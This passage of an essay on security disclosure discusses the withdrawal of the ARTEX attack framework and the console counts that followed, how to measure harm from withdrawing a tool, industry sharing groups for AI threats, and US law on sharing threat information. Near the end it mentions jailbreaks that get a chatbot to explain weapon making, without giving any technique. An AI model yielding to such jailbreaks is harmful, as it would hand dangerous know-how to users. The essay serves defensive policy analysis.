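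The withdrawal also helps ThreatBook commercially, because the closed edition it sells no longer competes with its own free one. Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes security motives for secrecy from commercial ones. A commercial motive doesn't make the security reason false, but outsiders should judge the withdrawal by its effects.

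ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October 2026 and said it would become closed source. Researchers at the security company Intezer counted the ARTEX consoles (the web pages from which users control the framework) visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that they found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal.

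The removal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading. Someone published an English translation the same day, and by 24 November users had copied it more than 6,900 times. After the removal, new consoles appeared at a rate of 900 to 1,300 a week, but this doesn't show that the removal made ARTEX more popular. Use was already growing rapidly before then. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, so most of the 831 that appeared before 8 October must date from September and early October, an average of roughly 150 a week. News coverage and the translation could explain much of the later rise, and nobody knows how many consoles would have appeared if the original had stayed online.

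The 8,427 consoles also don't represent 8,427 attackers. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new address counts twice, and many consoles belonged to researchers or authorised testers. Half of the consoles were reachable for no more than about eight days. About 4,200 were online in the final week, which is a better guide to current use. The count misses consoles that their owners hid from the internet, and probably those whose owners changed the small icon used to recognise ARTEX.

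To find out whether withdrawing a tool reduces harm, researchers would need to count attacks or victims before and after the withdrawal, then compare the change with the change for a similar tool that stayed online. A fall in the number of consoles wouldn't show that harm fell, because attackers might have hidden their consoles or switched tools.

The main lesson for the next developer is to decide who gets access to a tool before releasing it. Giving it first to verified testers leaves out some honest defenders, but the developer can still change course if attackers start to misuse it. Once thousands of people have copies, defenders do better looking for behaviour that different versions share, such as login attempts exactly one second apart, than relying on a list of addresses.

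### Sharing groups and the law that protects them

Sharing within a group is a compromise between publication and secrecy. Project Glasswing, which gave its members early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is a large recent example. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among the project's launch partners.

Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that organisations with access to the model praised it, while open-source maintainers struggled with the volume of bug reports from Mythos and similar models. A sharing group that sends its findings to volunteer maintainers should also send tested patches or people to help. Otherwise, its members may get defences sooner while the maintainers' backlog grows.

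Many industries also have a permanent group, called an information sharing and analysis centre, through which companies warn each other of attacks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Such a group could pass on a jailbreak quickly, but a developer outside it might not hear about it.

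Companies also worry that sharing could lead to lawsuits. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of attacks and defensive measures if they follow its rules, such as removing irrelevant personal information. It also exempts such sharing from antitrust law. The act lapsed on 1 October 2025, but Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Anything shared after that date will be protected only if Congress renews the act again.

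Even then, the act may not cover every jailbreak. Congress wrote it for threats to computer systems and the information on them, such as ways of defeating security controls. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon doesn't clearly fit, because the user hasn't broken into anything. Developers' lawyers may therefore be slower to approve sharing a jailbreak than a malicious file, even when the jailbreak is more dangerous.
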